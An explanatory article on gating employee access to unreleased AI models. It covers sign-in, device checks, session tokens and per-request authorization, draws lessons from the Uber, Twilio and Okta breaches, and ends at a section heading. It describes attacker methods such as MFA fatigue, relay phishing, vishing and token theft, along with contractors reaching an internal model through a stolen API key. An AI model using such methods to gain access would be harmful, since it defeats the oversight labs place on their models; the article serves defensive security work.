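# Controlling employee access to unreleased AI models: sign-in, device checks and per-request authorization

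## What the gate protects and how a request passes through it

Companies that build large AI models usually run the newest ones in-house for weeks or months before the public can use them, and they never release some models at all. Employees reach an unreleased model much as customers reach a public one. They type into a chat page or have a program send requests through an API (application programming interface, a fixed format in which one program calls another). Before a request reaches the model, software acting as a gate has to decide whether this person, on this computer, may use this model. Most of the techniques come from ordinary corporate security, but the models are unusually valuable and an unusually large number of people have a good reason to use them every day.

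The gate is the inference gateway, the service that every chat or API request passes through before it reaches a lab's models. "Inference" means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. The model sits on servers with specialised chips, and the employee's laptop never holds any part of it. The laptop sends text, the gateway forwards or refuses it, and if the text is forwarded, the model's reply comes back. If engineers leave open a second route to the same servers, an intruder can use it to bypass the gateway, however strong the gateway is.

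### Why so many people have access

A lab could restrict a new model to the team that trained it, but it would give up a lot of work. Anthropic has no current plans to release an internal model it calls Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that its staff use that model and another, Mythos 5, "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff using an earlier model, Mythos Preview. That figure should be treated with caution, since Anthropic also estimates that its research as a whole has sped up less than twofold. Even the smaller gain is a strong reason to give many employees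 access.

Internal use can also last for months. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before it was announced, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on how labs govern such models, reports that OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months.

Little is known about how many people can query an unreleased model at a given lab. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that access could extend to the whole company (perhaps with contractors), selected teams, or a few leaders, and that AI systems themselves could also be users. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose who has access, including approximate headcount and seniority. They note that neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what a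 developer should reveal about its internal deployments.

The few public figures are large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people could send prompts to Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026 through its human feedback platforms, where outside workers rate and probe a model's answers. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. The figure isn't a count of people with access to unreleased models, though a few of these contractors did gain such access, as described below. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed for Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), estimated that thousands of people probably gained access to Mythos Preview when Anthropic opened it to about 40 companies in April 2026.

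Access also differs by model. A second internal Anthropic model, Model 1, is not expected to be widely deployed even inside the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before any broader internal use of a new model as an agent, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The gate therefore has to distinguish between models as well as between employees and outsiders.

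### What an intruder with query access gains

An outsider who obtains one employee's access, and nothing else, can give the model any question or task that the employee could. The internal version may also refuse fewer requests than the public one. Labs experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that an internal user of such a model would have abilities that are unavailable in the public version.

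The intruder also keeps any code or analysis the model has already written, even after the account is closed. A competitor who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation.

The gate also protects knowledge of the model's existence and capabilities. A name in a drop-down menu reveals that the model exists, and an afternoon of testing reveals far more. Charnock and colleagues count early word of a new training run among the business secrets that a competitor could exploit. Such secrets can also leak without anyone querying the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the press learned of Mythos from a database that Anthropic had left publicly accessible.

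The intruder does not gain the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is. OpenAI described them as "sequences of numbers" in a file, in a 2024 post covered by The Decoder in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. The research organisation RAND concludes in its report on securing model weights that a thief who has them gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The thief can run the model on other hardware, train away its refusals and keep it for good. The lab keeps more control over someone with only query access, because every answer comes from its servers and it can log their prompts, slow them down or cut them off. The weights therefore need separate protection. The EU code calls for a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased parameters (another word for weights), and for controls against copying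 them to unmanaged devices, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The two kinds of access are harder to separate once a model has tools. An internal coding agent may be able to read repositories, run programs and reach other systems, and anyone who controls the agent can do the same through it. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), counts internal deployments among its highest-risk workloads because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and networks. If an agent has access to the place where the weights are stored, a stolen chat login could be the first step towards stealing the weights. An access review therefore has to cover what the model can access as well as who can use it.

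### The vocabulary of signing in

Authentication means establishing who someone is, and authorization means deciding what that person may do. Employees often pass the first check but not the second. A recruiter, for example, can prove that she works at the lab but still not be authorized to query a model reserved for one evaluation team.

Most large companies centralize authentication in an identity provider, a service that signs users in and confirms their identity to other services (Okta sells a well-known one). This allows single sign-on (SSO), where an employee signs in once to reach many services. SSO is convenient, but an attacker who gets through the sign-in can also reach many services. That is a good part of why companies add multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires two or more kinds of proof, such as a password and a device.

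After authentication, the service issues a session token, which is a cookie or other credential that keeps the user signed in so they don't have to authenticate again for every click. Session tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy. A bound token works only together with a private key held on a particular device, so a copy alone is useless.

### One request from start to finish

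Labs publish little about their internal gates, so the path below shows a model behind single sign-on, set up the way web services commonly are. The details will differ between labs.

1. An employee opens the internal chat page. The browser has no session token for it yet, so the page redirects the browser to the identity provider.
2. The employee proves who they are, say with a password and a touch on a hardware security key (a device holding a private key that signs sign-in challenges and cannot export the key). The identity provider may check the computer as well, for instance whether the employer manages it and whether its software is up to date.
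3. The identity provider sends the browser back to the chat page with a one-time code. The chat service exchanges that code, over its own connection to the identity provider, for a signed statement that names the user.
4. The chat service verifies the signature and gives the browser a session token. The identity provider has meanwhile set a session cookie of its own, which is why the next internal service opens without another sign-in.
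5. The employee picks a model and types a prompt. The browser sends the prompt, the model's name and the session token to the gateway.
6. The gateway checks that the token is valid and whose it is, that the device is acceptable, and that this user may query this model. If all three hold, it forwards the prompt to the servers that run the model. If any fails, it refuses.
7. The answer comes back through the gateway, which records who queried which model and when.

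Only steps 5 to 7 repeat for the rest of the day. An employee might sign in once at nine o'clock and send two hundred prompts by evening, with the session token identifying the employee each time. Even a very strong sign-in therefore protects only the first few seconds, and a thief who copies the token afterwards can bypass it.

An API call from a script goes through fewer checks and is usually less secure. A scheduled job that runs test questions overnight has no browser to redirect and no person present to touch a security key. The script instead sends the prompt with a stored secret, typically an API key, which is a long random string that the gateway matches to an owner. The gateway can still check whether that owner may use the model, but the script skips steps 1 to 4. An API key is also a bearer token, often a long-lived one, and copies tend to end up in configuration files, code repositories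 and chat messages. The alternative is to give the program a workload identity, which is short-lived and verifiable, in place of a stored secret.

Neither path depends on which network the request comes from. The older arrangement puts internal services on a company network and gives remote staff a VPN (virtual private network), an encrypted connection that makes a distant computer part of that network. This is too weak to protect a model, because it controls only which machines get onto the network. Someone who steals a VPN login or infects one office laptop has passed the only barrier. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, observe that attackers who breach such a perimeter can move from system to system unhindered. They compare it to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted and shares the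 same boarding area. Zero trust grants access by identity, device and context, never by network location alone. It assumes that an attacker is already on the company's network, and it puts the checkpoint as close as possible to what it protects, here the model. *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security* describes how Google put its internal applications on the public internet behind an access proxy. A lab can keep its VPN as an extra obstacle, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to mix the two approaches. They also allow that the requester may have been checked only "sometime recently", so a new decision by the gateway can still rely on a sign-in from hours before.

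### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker does not need to defeat the whole path. One weak point is enough, and there are six places to look for it.

| Entry point | Where it lies on the path | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Step 2 | Tricks the employee into giving up the proof or approving a false request, as happened at Uber and Twilio in 2022 |
| Recovery | A side door to step 2 | Poses as an employee who has lost a key and persuades the help desk to enrol a new one |
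| Device | Under every step | Takes over the employee's computer and sends prompts from it while the real user is signed in |
| Session | Between steps 4 and 5 | Copies the session token and uses it elsewhere, with no sign-in at all |
| Policy | Step 6 | Uses a valid account to reach a model that the rules should have closed to it |
| Program credentials | The API path | Finds or extracts an API key and calls the model directly |

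Two of these points, policy and program credentials, were involved in the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it, using the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the group then guessed the model's location, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. If the gateway checks every request against a list of who may use which model, a contractor who isn't listed for that model can't get in even with the right address.

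Anthropic's risk report, according to The Next Web, describes a few contractors at data-labelling vendors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and then used models outside their assigned work. (The month, model and contractors match the Bloomberg story, but it is unclear whether both describe the same event.) The access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. If the key had worked only for the models the contractors needed, it would not have given them access to Mythos Preview, regardless of how they obtained it.

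Policy can also fail without an intruder. The 50,000 people on the feedback platforms had legitimate access, but for eleven months a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological filters on their traffic. It also disabled the logging of flagged messages, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts of about 133 million exchanges to find out what had gone through. Its review found no clearly concerning misuse.

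## Working out the attacks from the Uber, Twilio and Okta breaches

In 2022 intruders got into Uber, the communications company Twilio, and a support contractor's computer that was signed in to Okta's internal tools. According to the companies' own reports, the Uber intruder used MFA fatigue (sending a user repeated approval prompts until the user accepts one). Twilio's employees typed their credentials into fake sign-in pages, and the intruder in the Okta case took remote control of the contractor's computer after the real user had signed in. Writers on security often group the three as examples of MFA fatigue and session-token theft, but only Uber reported MFA fatigue, and none of the companies reported a stolen session token in these breaches. Okta disclosed a separate, well-documented token theft in October 2023.

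The difference between these attacks affects which control a lab should put in first. A cap on approval prompts might have prevented the Uber breach, but it would not have helped Twilio or Okta.

### Uber: one approval was enough

The attack on Uber in September 2022 began when malware infected an outside contractor's personal device and exposed the contractor's Uber password, which the attacker probably then bought on the dark web, according to Uber's *Security update* (2022). Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received a request to approve the login. These requests kept the attacker out until the contractor eventually accepted one.

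An employee can only approve or deny a sign-in prompt, and the attacker can repeat it as often as the system allows. *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), an inquiry by the government officials and private-sector experts on the US Cyber Safety Review Board, describes the same tactic. It covers Lapsus$, the extortion group that Uber blamed, and similar groups. Attackers sometimes sent the prompts late at night. In a few cases they also posed as the help desk in a chat message and urged the employee to approve.

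Once inside, the attacker moved on to several other employees' accounts, which gave elevated permissions in several tools, including Slack and Google's office software. Uber doesn't explain how the attacker got from one contractor's account to the others. The usual explanation is that the attacker found a carelessly stored credential. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) describes a shared network folder holding scripts in Microsoft's PowerShell language that contained administrator credentials. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists the same mistake without naming Uber, but it cites an analysis of the Uber breach by the security firm CyberArk. According to KPMG, screenshots posted by the attacker showed Uber's cloud accounts, its security software and a sign-in service. Access that broad fits an administrator's credential much better than a contractor's, so the scripts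 are the most likely route.

The attacker did less damage than their access allowed. They posted a message to the whole company on Slack, changed network settings so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image, downloaded Slack messages and accessed invoice data. They also opened Uber's dashboard of reported security bugs, but Uber had already fixed the bugs they could see. Uber reported no sign that the attacker had reached the databases of sensitive user information or changed any code, but its investigation was still running when it wrote this, four days after its first notice. To get the attacker out, Uber blocked accounts or forced password resets, replaced the keys to many internal services, stopped changes to its code and made employees sign in again.

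Hardware security keys would have stopped this attack at the first login. A security key has to respond to the login challenge on the computer where the login takes place, and the attacker's computer had no key. The contractor would have received no login request to approve.

A second check in front of the administrative tools would have limited the damage after the login succeeded. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends making users authenticate again with a phishing-resistant method before every sensitive action, such as raising their own privileges. This would have stopped an attacker who had only a password from a script, provided the tools refused every credential that came without the extra proof. Scripts can't supply that proof, so the credentials stored in them also have to be removed.

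### Twilio: credentials typed into a fake page

On 29 June 2022, a caller talked a Twilio employee into giving up credentials and used them to see contact details for a limited number of customers. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the same people were probably behind the larger attack that followed.

In mid-July the attackers sent hundreds of text messages to current and former Twilio employees. The texts appeared to come from the IT department and warned of an expired password or a changed schedule. They linked to addresses such as twilio-okta.com or twilio-sso.com, which showed a copy of the Okta page where staff normally signed in. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools and read customer data. Twilio learned of the access on 4 August and last saw the attackers on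 9 August.

As Twilio investigated, its count of affected customers rose from about 125 on 10 August to 163 two weeks later and 209 in October, out of a total of more than 270,000. The attackers also registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 users of Authy, a Twilio app for sign-in codes. Twilio found no evidence that they had obtained customers' passwords, authentication tokens or API keys.

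The June call and the July texts both worked because an employee could hand over everything needed to sign in. Twilio contained the first incident quickly, but that did not change how employees signed in. A few weeks later, the attackers returned with a method that took less effort and reached hundreds of people.

A hardware security key would have been the first control to stop the texts from working, though for a different reason than at Uber. The key's proof is valid only for the genuine site, so an employee fooled by twilio-okta.com still has nothing useful to give it. Twilio reached the same conclusion and gave every employee a FIDO2 token, a security key built to an open industry standard. The same campaign sent texts to at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in under a minute, but Cloudflare withstood it (Cloudflare, 2022).

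The next control was to limit the damage by restricting what each employee's account could do in the administrative tools. After the breach, Twilio removed or restricted some of the tools' functions. It also made the tokens for applications behind Okta refresh more often, which shortens the time an attacker can use a session they have opened.

### The campaign behind the Twilio texts

Twilio was one target among many. The security company Group-IB traced the texts to a campaign that it named 0ktapus, because the fake pages imitated Okta's, and found 169 web domains that the attackers had used. Since March 2022 the campaign had collected 9,931 sets of user credentials and 5,441 MFA codes. The victims' email addresses belonged to 136 different domains, which Group-IB's *0ktapus campaign*, its press release, rounds to "over 130 organizations". (The release also gives the number of accounts as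 "9,931 thousand", a slip.)

Only 3,120 of the 9,931 records included an email address, so the rest may well contain organisations that Group-IB could not identify. But the records count what people typed into fake pages, and some of those credentials may never have given the attackers access to anything. Codes still gave little protection against this kind of page, since the attackers collected more than one code for every two sets of credentials.

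The method was simple. A victim entered a username and password on the first page, and a second page asked for the MFA code. The phishing kit sent what it collected to a channel on the messaging service Telegram. A one-time code expires quickly, and the pages could not interact with the victim or log in by themselves. Group-IB concluded that the attackers were most likely watching the channel and using each code as it arrived. This is relay phishing with a person doing the relaying. (In true relay phishing, the fake page itself passes the victim's entries to the real site and keeps the resulting session.)

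The attackers don't seem to have been experts. After collecting a code, their kit made the browser download the desktop version of AnyDesk, a remote-control program, even though the texts had sent victims to the page on their phones. Group-IB took that as a possible sign of inexperience. The company got a copy of the kit because someone, apparently one of the attackers, had submitted its download link to a public virus scanner.

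The attackers probably captured Twilio employees' MFA codes. Twilio doesn't say so outright, but it reports that researchers had seen the group harvest one-time passwords elsewhere and that the attack on its own staff used similar tactics. Captured codes would explain how the attackers got past a second factor, if the affected tools required one.

The attacks also harmed companies whose own employees had made no mistake. Twilio was one of two services that delivered sign-in codes by text for Okta's customers. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, named after Okta's term for the attackers, reports that Twilio notified Okta on 8 August that the attackers had accessed data relevant to it. Okta moved its text messages towards the other provider. According to Group-IB, the messaging app Signal, which used Twilio to verify phone numbers, reported that the attackers had probably hacked about 1,900 of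 its users' accounts. A lab that accepts texted codes relies on the phone network and on the security of the company that sends the codes.

Attackers are still phishing sign-in pages of this kind. Silent Push's *Special Alert*, which the security vendor updated in June 2026, describes a campaign that targeted accounts at Okta and other single sign-on services in more than 100 large organisations, though that number does not show how many were breached. It attributes the campaign to an alliance of Lapsus$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters. The attackers now use live phishing panels, so they no longer depend on a static page like the one in 2022.

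### Okta: a stranger at a signed-in computer

Okta's breach came first, in January 2022, and it involved neither a worn-down user nor a fake page. Okta used an outside company, Sitel, for some of its customer support. Okta (2022) published a timeline of the incident in March, after Lapsus$ had posted screenshots, and the final findings followed in April. Together they give this sequence:

| Time (UTC where an hour is given) | Event |
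|---|---|
| 16 January | First day of the period in which the intruder had access to Sitel's systems |
| 20 January, 23:18 | Okta receives an alert that someone in a new location has tried to add a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account; the engineer does not accept the MFA challenge |
| 21 January, 00:28 | Okta ends the engineer's sessions and suspends the account |
| 21 January, hour not given | The intruder controls a Sitel engineer's workstation for 25 minutes |
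| 10 March | A forensic firm delivers its report to Sitel |
| 17 March | Okta receives a summary |
| 22 March, 03:30 | Lapsus$ posts screenshots taken from the workstation |
| 22 March, 12:27 | Okta receives the full report |

MFA worked here, since the engineer did not accept the challenge and the intruder never signed in to an Okta account directly. Instead the intruder used remote desktop software to operate a computer that was already signed in. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left unattended in a coffee shop. The intruder did not need to copy a token off the computer, because the computer itself sent every request. Those requests would have passed a gate that checked only the user and the session, because they came from the right employee's valid session on the usual computer.

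The intruder opened two customers' accounts in SuperUser, Okta's internal support tool, and viewed some information in Slack and the ticketing system Jira. Okta (2022) reported when it closed the investigation that all attempts to change settings, reset passwords or MFA, or act as a customer had failed. The posts don't give the time of day for the 25 minutes of access, so it is unclear whether suspending the account ended that access.

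Okta's public account of its breach changed over those weeks. On 22 March Okta (2022) described the January events as an "unsuccessful attempt" to compromise an engineer's account. That was accurate about the account, but in the same statement Okta acknowledged that an attacker had had access to a support engineer's laptop, which Sitel owned and managed, between 16 and 21 January. In its next post Okta said that up to 366 customers, about 2.5 per cent of the total, could have been affected. It had counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened during the five days. By April Okta had reduced the number to two. Okta's figure fell because it had started from the worst case, whereas Twilio's rose because Twilio counted cases as it confirmed them. An outsider judging an early breach notice needs to know which method the company used.

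It is harder to name a single control that would certainly have stopped this breach. The best candidate is a rule that admits only managed devices (computers that Okta enrols, configures and can inspect) and blocks any that show signs of compromise. Okta began directly managing all third-party devices that access its support tools, citing faster response and better visibility. It did not claim that this would have prevented the takeover. Malware can infect managed computers too, but if Okta had managed the workstation, it would not have had to wait two months for another company's report on what had happened there.

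Narrow permissions limited the damage. Okta had built SuperUser so that support engineers could not create or delete users or download customer databases, so the intruder could not do these things either. A step-up check would have limited the damage further. If SuperUser had required a touch on a security key before opening each customer's account, the remote intruder could not have opened one unless the engineer at the desk touched the key by mistake. An intruder with 25 minutes at a model's chat page could send dozens of prompts.

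### What the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$, which had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers, attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies from late 2021 until late 2022. They bought passwords, deceived employees, paid insiders and searched company systems for badly stored secrets, but used no previously unknown software flaws. Because members moved between groups and the groups shared methods, the Board did not try to settle who had carried out each attack and instead studied the methods of the wider set, including the 0ktapus attackers.

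Its main finding on sign-in was that the kinds of MFA in wide use were not enough against these groups. Codes sent by text message or voice call were the weakest. Attackers could receive these codes themselves after a fraudulent SIM swap, in which a phone company moves the victim's number to a SIM card that the attacker controls. Lapsus$ advertised up to $20,000 a week for phone company insiders who would carry out these swaps. Number matching, where the user enters a number displayed during the login, helped some organisations. Hardware-backed FIDO2 sign-in was the most resilient.

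The summary of the Board's review also lists organisations with "application or token-based" MFA as especially resilient. That phrase can't cover apps that ask only for a tap on "approve", because they are open to the kind of attack that worked at Uber, which the review describes at length. One organisation the Board studied removed push approvals altogether after its incident.

Stronger sign-in would not have blocked every way in. Attackers who had got in registered their own devices for MFA, so they could return looking like legitimate users. They phoned support staff and persuaded them to reset credentials. They paid employees and contractors to hand over access, approve a prompt or carry out the work themselves. The Board found that expensive security software on computers did not protect employees' identities against deception. It also found that some companies had left their outsourcing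 firms, which had sensitive access, out of their risk planning. Letting staff work on personal computers saved money but gave attackers a way into the company through those devices.

Some attackers also stole session tokens, although this was not the method used in the three breaches. Some ran their fake pages on Evilginx2, a toolkit that captures the session token along with the password. Others bought data collected by infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords and browser cookies from infected machines. The Board suggested replacing cookies automatically, perhaps every hour, and supported early proposals for tying them to a device's hardware.

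The Board heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals, but it could not compel anyone to take part, and some companies known to have been hit declined. It ranked sign-in methods using what investigators and victims reported, without a measured rate of successful attacks for each method. The ranking still fits how the Uber and Twilio breaches worked, since a key would have blocked the first step in each.

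### Attacks that an internal model gate must withstand

Attackers used each method below in 2022, either in one of the three breaches or in the wider set the Board studied. An intruder who wants to query an unreleased model could use any of them.

1. **Password reuse.** The attacker buys or steals an employee's or contractor's password and tries it at the lab's identity provider.
2. **MFA fatigue.** The attacker sends approval prompts until the employee accepts one.
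3. **Relay phishing.** A fake sign-in page collects the password and code, and a person or a program uses them on the real site before the code expires.
4. **Code interception.** The attacker takes over the employee's phone number, or breaks into the company that delivers the codes.
5. **False enrolment.** The attacker registers a device or key of their own, either from inside a captured account or by deceiving the help desk.
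6. **Device takeover.** The attacker operates a computer on which the employee has already signed in, and the prompts reach the gateway from the right machine.
7. **Session-token theft.** The attacker copies the token from a browser or a phishing toolkit and sends prompts from another computer.
8. **Secret harvesting.** An intruder with a low-level account searches scripts, chat messages and shared folders for an API key or an administrator's password that opens the model.
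9. **Insider misuse.** An employee or contractor with genuine access sells it, or runs the attacker's prompts for money.

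## Choosing a sign-in method that cannot be phished or worn down

Four of the nine attacks above, from password reuse to code interception, work because the attacker can collect or trigger the proof of identity remotely. A hardware security key stops all four if the account allows no weaker sign-in method. Most passkeys do too. Passkeys are sign-in credentials that are built on the same standards as hardware keys and can be stored on a phone, a laptop or a hardware key.

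### How the common methods compare

An authenticator app generates its codes on the phone itself, so an attacker can't intercept them with a SIM swap, as they can with text-message codes. App codes also expire faster. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) puts their lifetime at 30 to 60 seconds, while texted codes may work for hours or even days. An attacker can still use either kind of code if a fake sign-in page collects it before it expires.

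Small hardware devices that display a code have the same weakness, because the code works for whoever types it first. *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, correctly lists these codes as vulnerable to phishing, although *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (Mattukat and Lichter, 2026) describes them as phishing-resistant. A lab whose supplier offers "hardware tokens" should ask whether they display codes or sign challenges.

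With push approval, an employee only has to tap their phone. Number matching also requires them to enter the number shown on the sign-in screen. Passkeys and hardware security keys respond to a mathematical challenge tied to the genuine site, with no code or remote approval.

| Method | Against MFA fatigue | Against relay phishing | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | No button to press by mistake | Fails | SIM swaps and breaches at the company that delivers the codes |
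| App code | No button to press by mistake | Fails | A caller can ask for the code |
| Push approval | Fails | Fails if the employee thinks the prompt is their own | One careless tap is enough |
| Push with number matching | Stops nearly all blind approvals | Fails | A caller or a fake page can supply the number |
| Synced passkey | No prompt to send | Holds | Copies may reach devices the lab doesn't manage |
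| Hardware security key | No prompt to send | Holds | Loss of the key, and whatever method replaces it |

CISA ranks the methods in much the same order, with text and voice codes at the bottom as a "last resort". It ranks app codes and number matching equally, and both above plain push approval.

### What fifty prompts can do

Suppose an attacker has an employee's password and the lab uses plain push approval. Every sign-in attempt sends one prompt. If the employee accepts each prompt with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts succeeds is:

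1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, an attacker who sends 10 prompts succeeds about 10% of the time. The chance of success rises to about 39% with 50 prompts, passes 50% at 69, and reaches about 95% at 300. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) describes attackers generating hundreds of prompts in a short period, so an attacker can send that many.

The 1% comes from *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022), which reports from Microsoft's studies that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. The figure doesn't measure how people respond to later prompts. An employee who has refused 49 prompts may have called the security team, or may be half asleep and ready to approve the next one just to stop the notifications. The independence assumption is therefore doubtful for repeated prompts to one person.

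It is more plausible for 50 different people. An attacker who has bought 50 employees' passwords can send one prompt to each and again has about a 39% chance of getting in. Each employee sees only one stray prompt. A cap on prompts per user would not stop this, so the lab also has to watch for refused prompts across the whole company. A refused prompt usually means someone else knows the password. CISA advises investigating each one, and Weinert suggests forcing a password change when a risky attempt fails at this step.

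Number matching makes an attack by repeated prompts less likely to succeed because the employee has to enter a number that appears on the attacker's screen, which the employee can't see. Suppose the same 1% of employees who would have tapped "approve" type a random two-digit number instead. Each prompt then succeeds about once in 10,000 times, and 50 prompts give the attacker about a 0.5% chance of getting in. Some apps let the user choose from a short list instead, which is much weaker. If the list has three numbers, a random tap is right a third of the time, and 50 prompts give the attacker about a 15% chance.

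Weinert reports that number matching, combined with details of where the sign-in came from, eliminated MFA fatigue attacks in live customer environments. Weinert gives no counts, and Microsoft sells the product, but the result is consistent with how number matching works. Microsoft later made number matching standard for push notifications in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

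### How a caller gets past number matching

Weinert pointed out that an attacker would now have to pass the number to the user through a separate channel, "which the user shouldn't accept". But many people do accept a number given to them over the phone.

Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes how these calls work. The attacker learns employees' names and the phone number that the company's IT support calls from, then calls an employee from what appears to be that number. The attacker gives the employee a reason to visit a fake sign-in page. When the employee enters a password, the attacker types it into the real page and sees what further proof is required. If the real page uses number matching, the attacker tells the employee to expect a prompt and reads out the matching number. The attacker also changes the fake page during the call to fit what they are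 telling the employee.

An employee can fall for this attack without being worn down or careless. They believe they are signing in, the prompt appears on their phone when they expect it, and the number given on the call is correct. The location shown in the prompt might reveal the attack, but the caller can prepare an explanation for it.

Criminals now sell this as a service. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) describes a web console where hired callers talk to victims while a manager controls the fake pages and collects the credentials. ("Vishing" is phishing by voice.) The manager's menu includes number matching as a routine step. Diallo, who works for Okta, reports that operators can launch a new campaign in minutes.

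If a lab uses plain push approval, number matching is still worth switching on the same day, but it isn't enough on its own. Okta says phishing-resistant methods protect users against these calls. It sells one such method, but it also recommends passkeys in general, and they work for a reason that doesn't depend on any company's product.

### How WebAuthn registers a key and signs a user in

WebAuthn (Web Authentication) is the standard that lets a website request a signature from a key through the browser. A second standard, CTAP, covers communication between the browser and a separate key, and the two together are known as FIDO2. WebAuthn grew out of an earlier standard, U2F, and has the same main steps. *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues at Google, describes the design of U2F.

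Everything rests on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can check them but can't make them. Registration creates the pair:

1. The identity provider's server sends the browser a challenge, which is a long random value.
2. The browser packages the challenge with the site's origin, meaning the start of its web address, such as `https://login.lab.example`. It passes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of this package to the security key, together with the site's identity.
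3. The employee touches the security key, which generates a new key pair for this site alone.
4. The security key returns the public key and a certificate that identifies its make or model. The server checks the reply and stores the public key with the employee's account.

The private key never leaves the device in usable form. In Lang and colleagues' implementation, the device encrypts each private key with a secret that only it holds, and the website stores the encrypted result. This lets a tiny device serve any number of websites. An attacker who steals a website's database of public keys can't use it to sign in, because the website holds no usable secret.

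Signing in uses the pair:

1. The server sends a fresh challenge and says which registered keys it will accept.
2. The browser packages the challenge with the origin of the page that is actually open, and passes the hash on to the security key.
3. The security key looks for a private key that it made for this site. If there is none, it refuses.
4. The employee touches the security key. It signs the site's identity, a note that somebody touched it, a counter and the hash.
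5. The server checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just issued, that the origin is its own and that the counter has gone up.

Because the challenge is fresh, an attacker can't reuse an old signature. The counter can reveal a cloned key, since the copy and the original will eventually report numbers out of order. The touch ensures that software alone can't produce a signature, though it proves only that somebody touched the device. A lab can also require a PIN or a fingerprint so that someone who steals the security key can't use it.

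### Where a relayed attempt fails

Suppose an attacker puts a copy of the sign-in page at `lab-login.example` and an employee enters a password there. The attacker's computer enters the password at the real site, receives a challenge and passes it to the fake page. If the site used texted codes, the attack would now be close to succeeding. With this sign-in method, the attacker has three ways to continue, all of which fail.

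If a fake sign-in page requests the key pair made for the real site, the browser refuses because the page comes from a different domain. If the page requests a key pair for its own domain, the security key has none to use. An attacker could first persuade the employee to register the security key with the fake site, but this would create a new key pair, and the real site would reject the signature because it has no record of the new public key.

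The employee doesn't have to notice the address for this to work. *Web Authentication*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, explains that the browser and the authenticator (the key or other device that signs) jointly enforce this restriction. This requires some trust in the browser, because the security key relies on it to identify the website.

The lab also controls how narrowly its keys are restricted. A site may tie its keys to a whole domain, and then a page on any subdomain can ask for a signature. An attacker who takes over a neglected test site under `lab.example` could exploit this if the server doesn't check the exact origin. The latest version of the standard also lets one passkey work across several related domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. The lab can guard against these risks by tying keys to the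 sign-in host itself, accepting only origins on a short list, and leaving the related-domains feature off.

MFA fatigue fails against phishing-resistant sign-in because the challenge goes to the attacker's own computer, so nothing appears on the employee's phone or laptop to approve by mistake. The same would have happened at Uber if it had used this kind of sign-in.

Cross-device sign-in is a partial exception. It lets an employee use a passkey on their phone to sign in on a computer that has none. The computer displays a QR code, the employee scans it with the phone, and the phone signs the challenge. An attacker can open the genuine site on their own computer and copy the QR code onto a fake page. The origin check doesn't catch this, because the attacker's browser is at the genuine site. The standard flow instead uses Bluetooth to check that the phone is close to the computer that started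 the sign-in, so the attack fails if the attacker's computer is in another city.

An attacker in the same café might pass the Bluetooth check, and simpler QR sign-ins that don't use WebAuthn may have no such check at all. A lab that allows phones should confirm that its identity provider enforces it. For unreleased models, enrolling no phones is safer, because a phone with no registered passkey can't complete the QR sign-in.

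### Synced and device-bound passkeys

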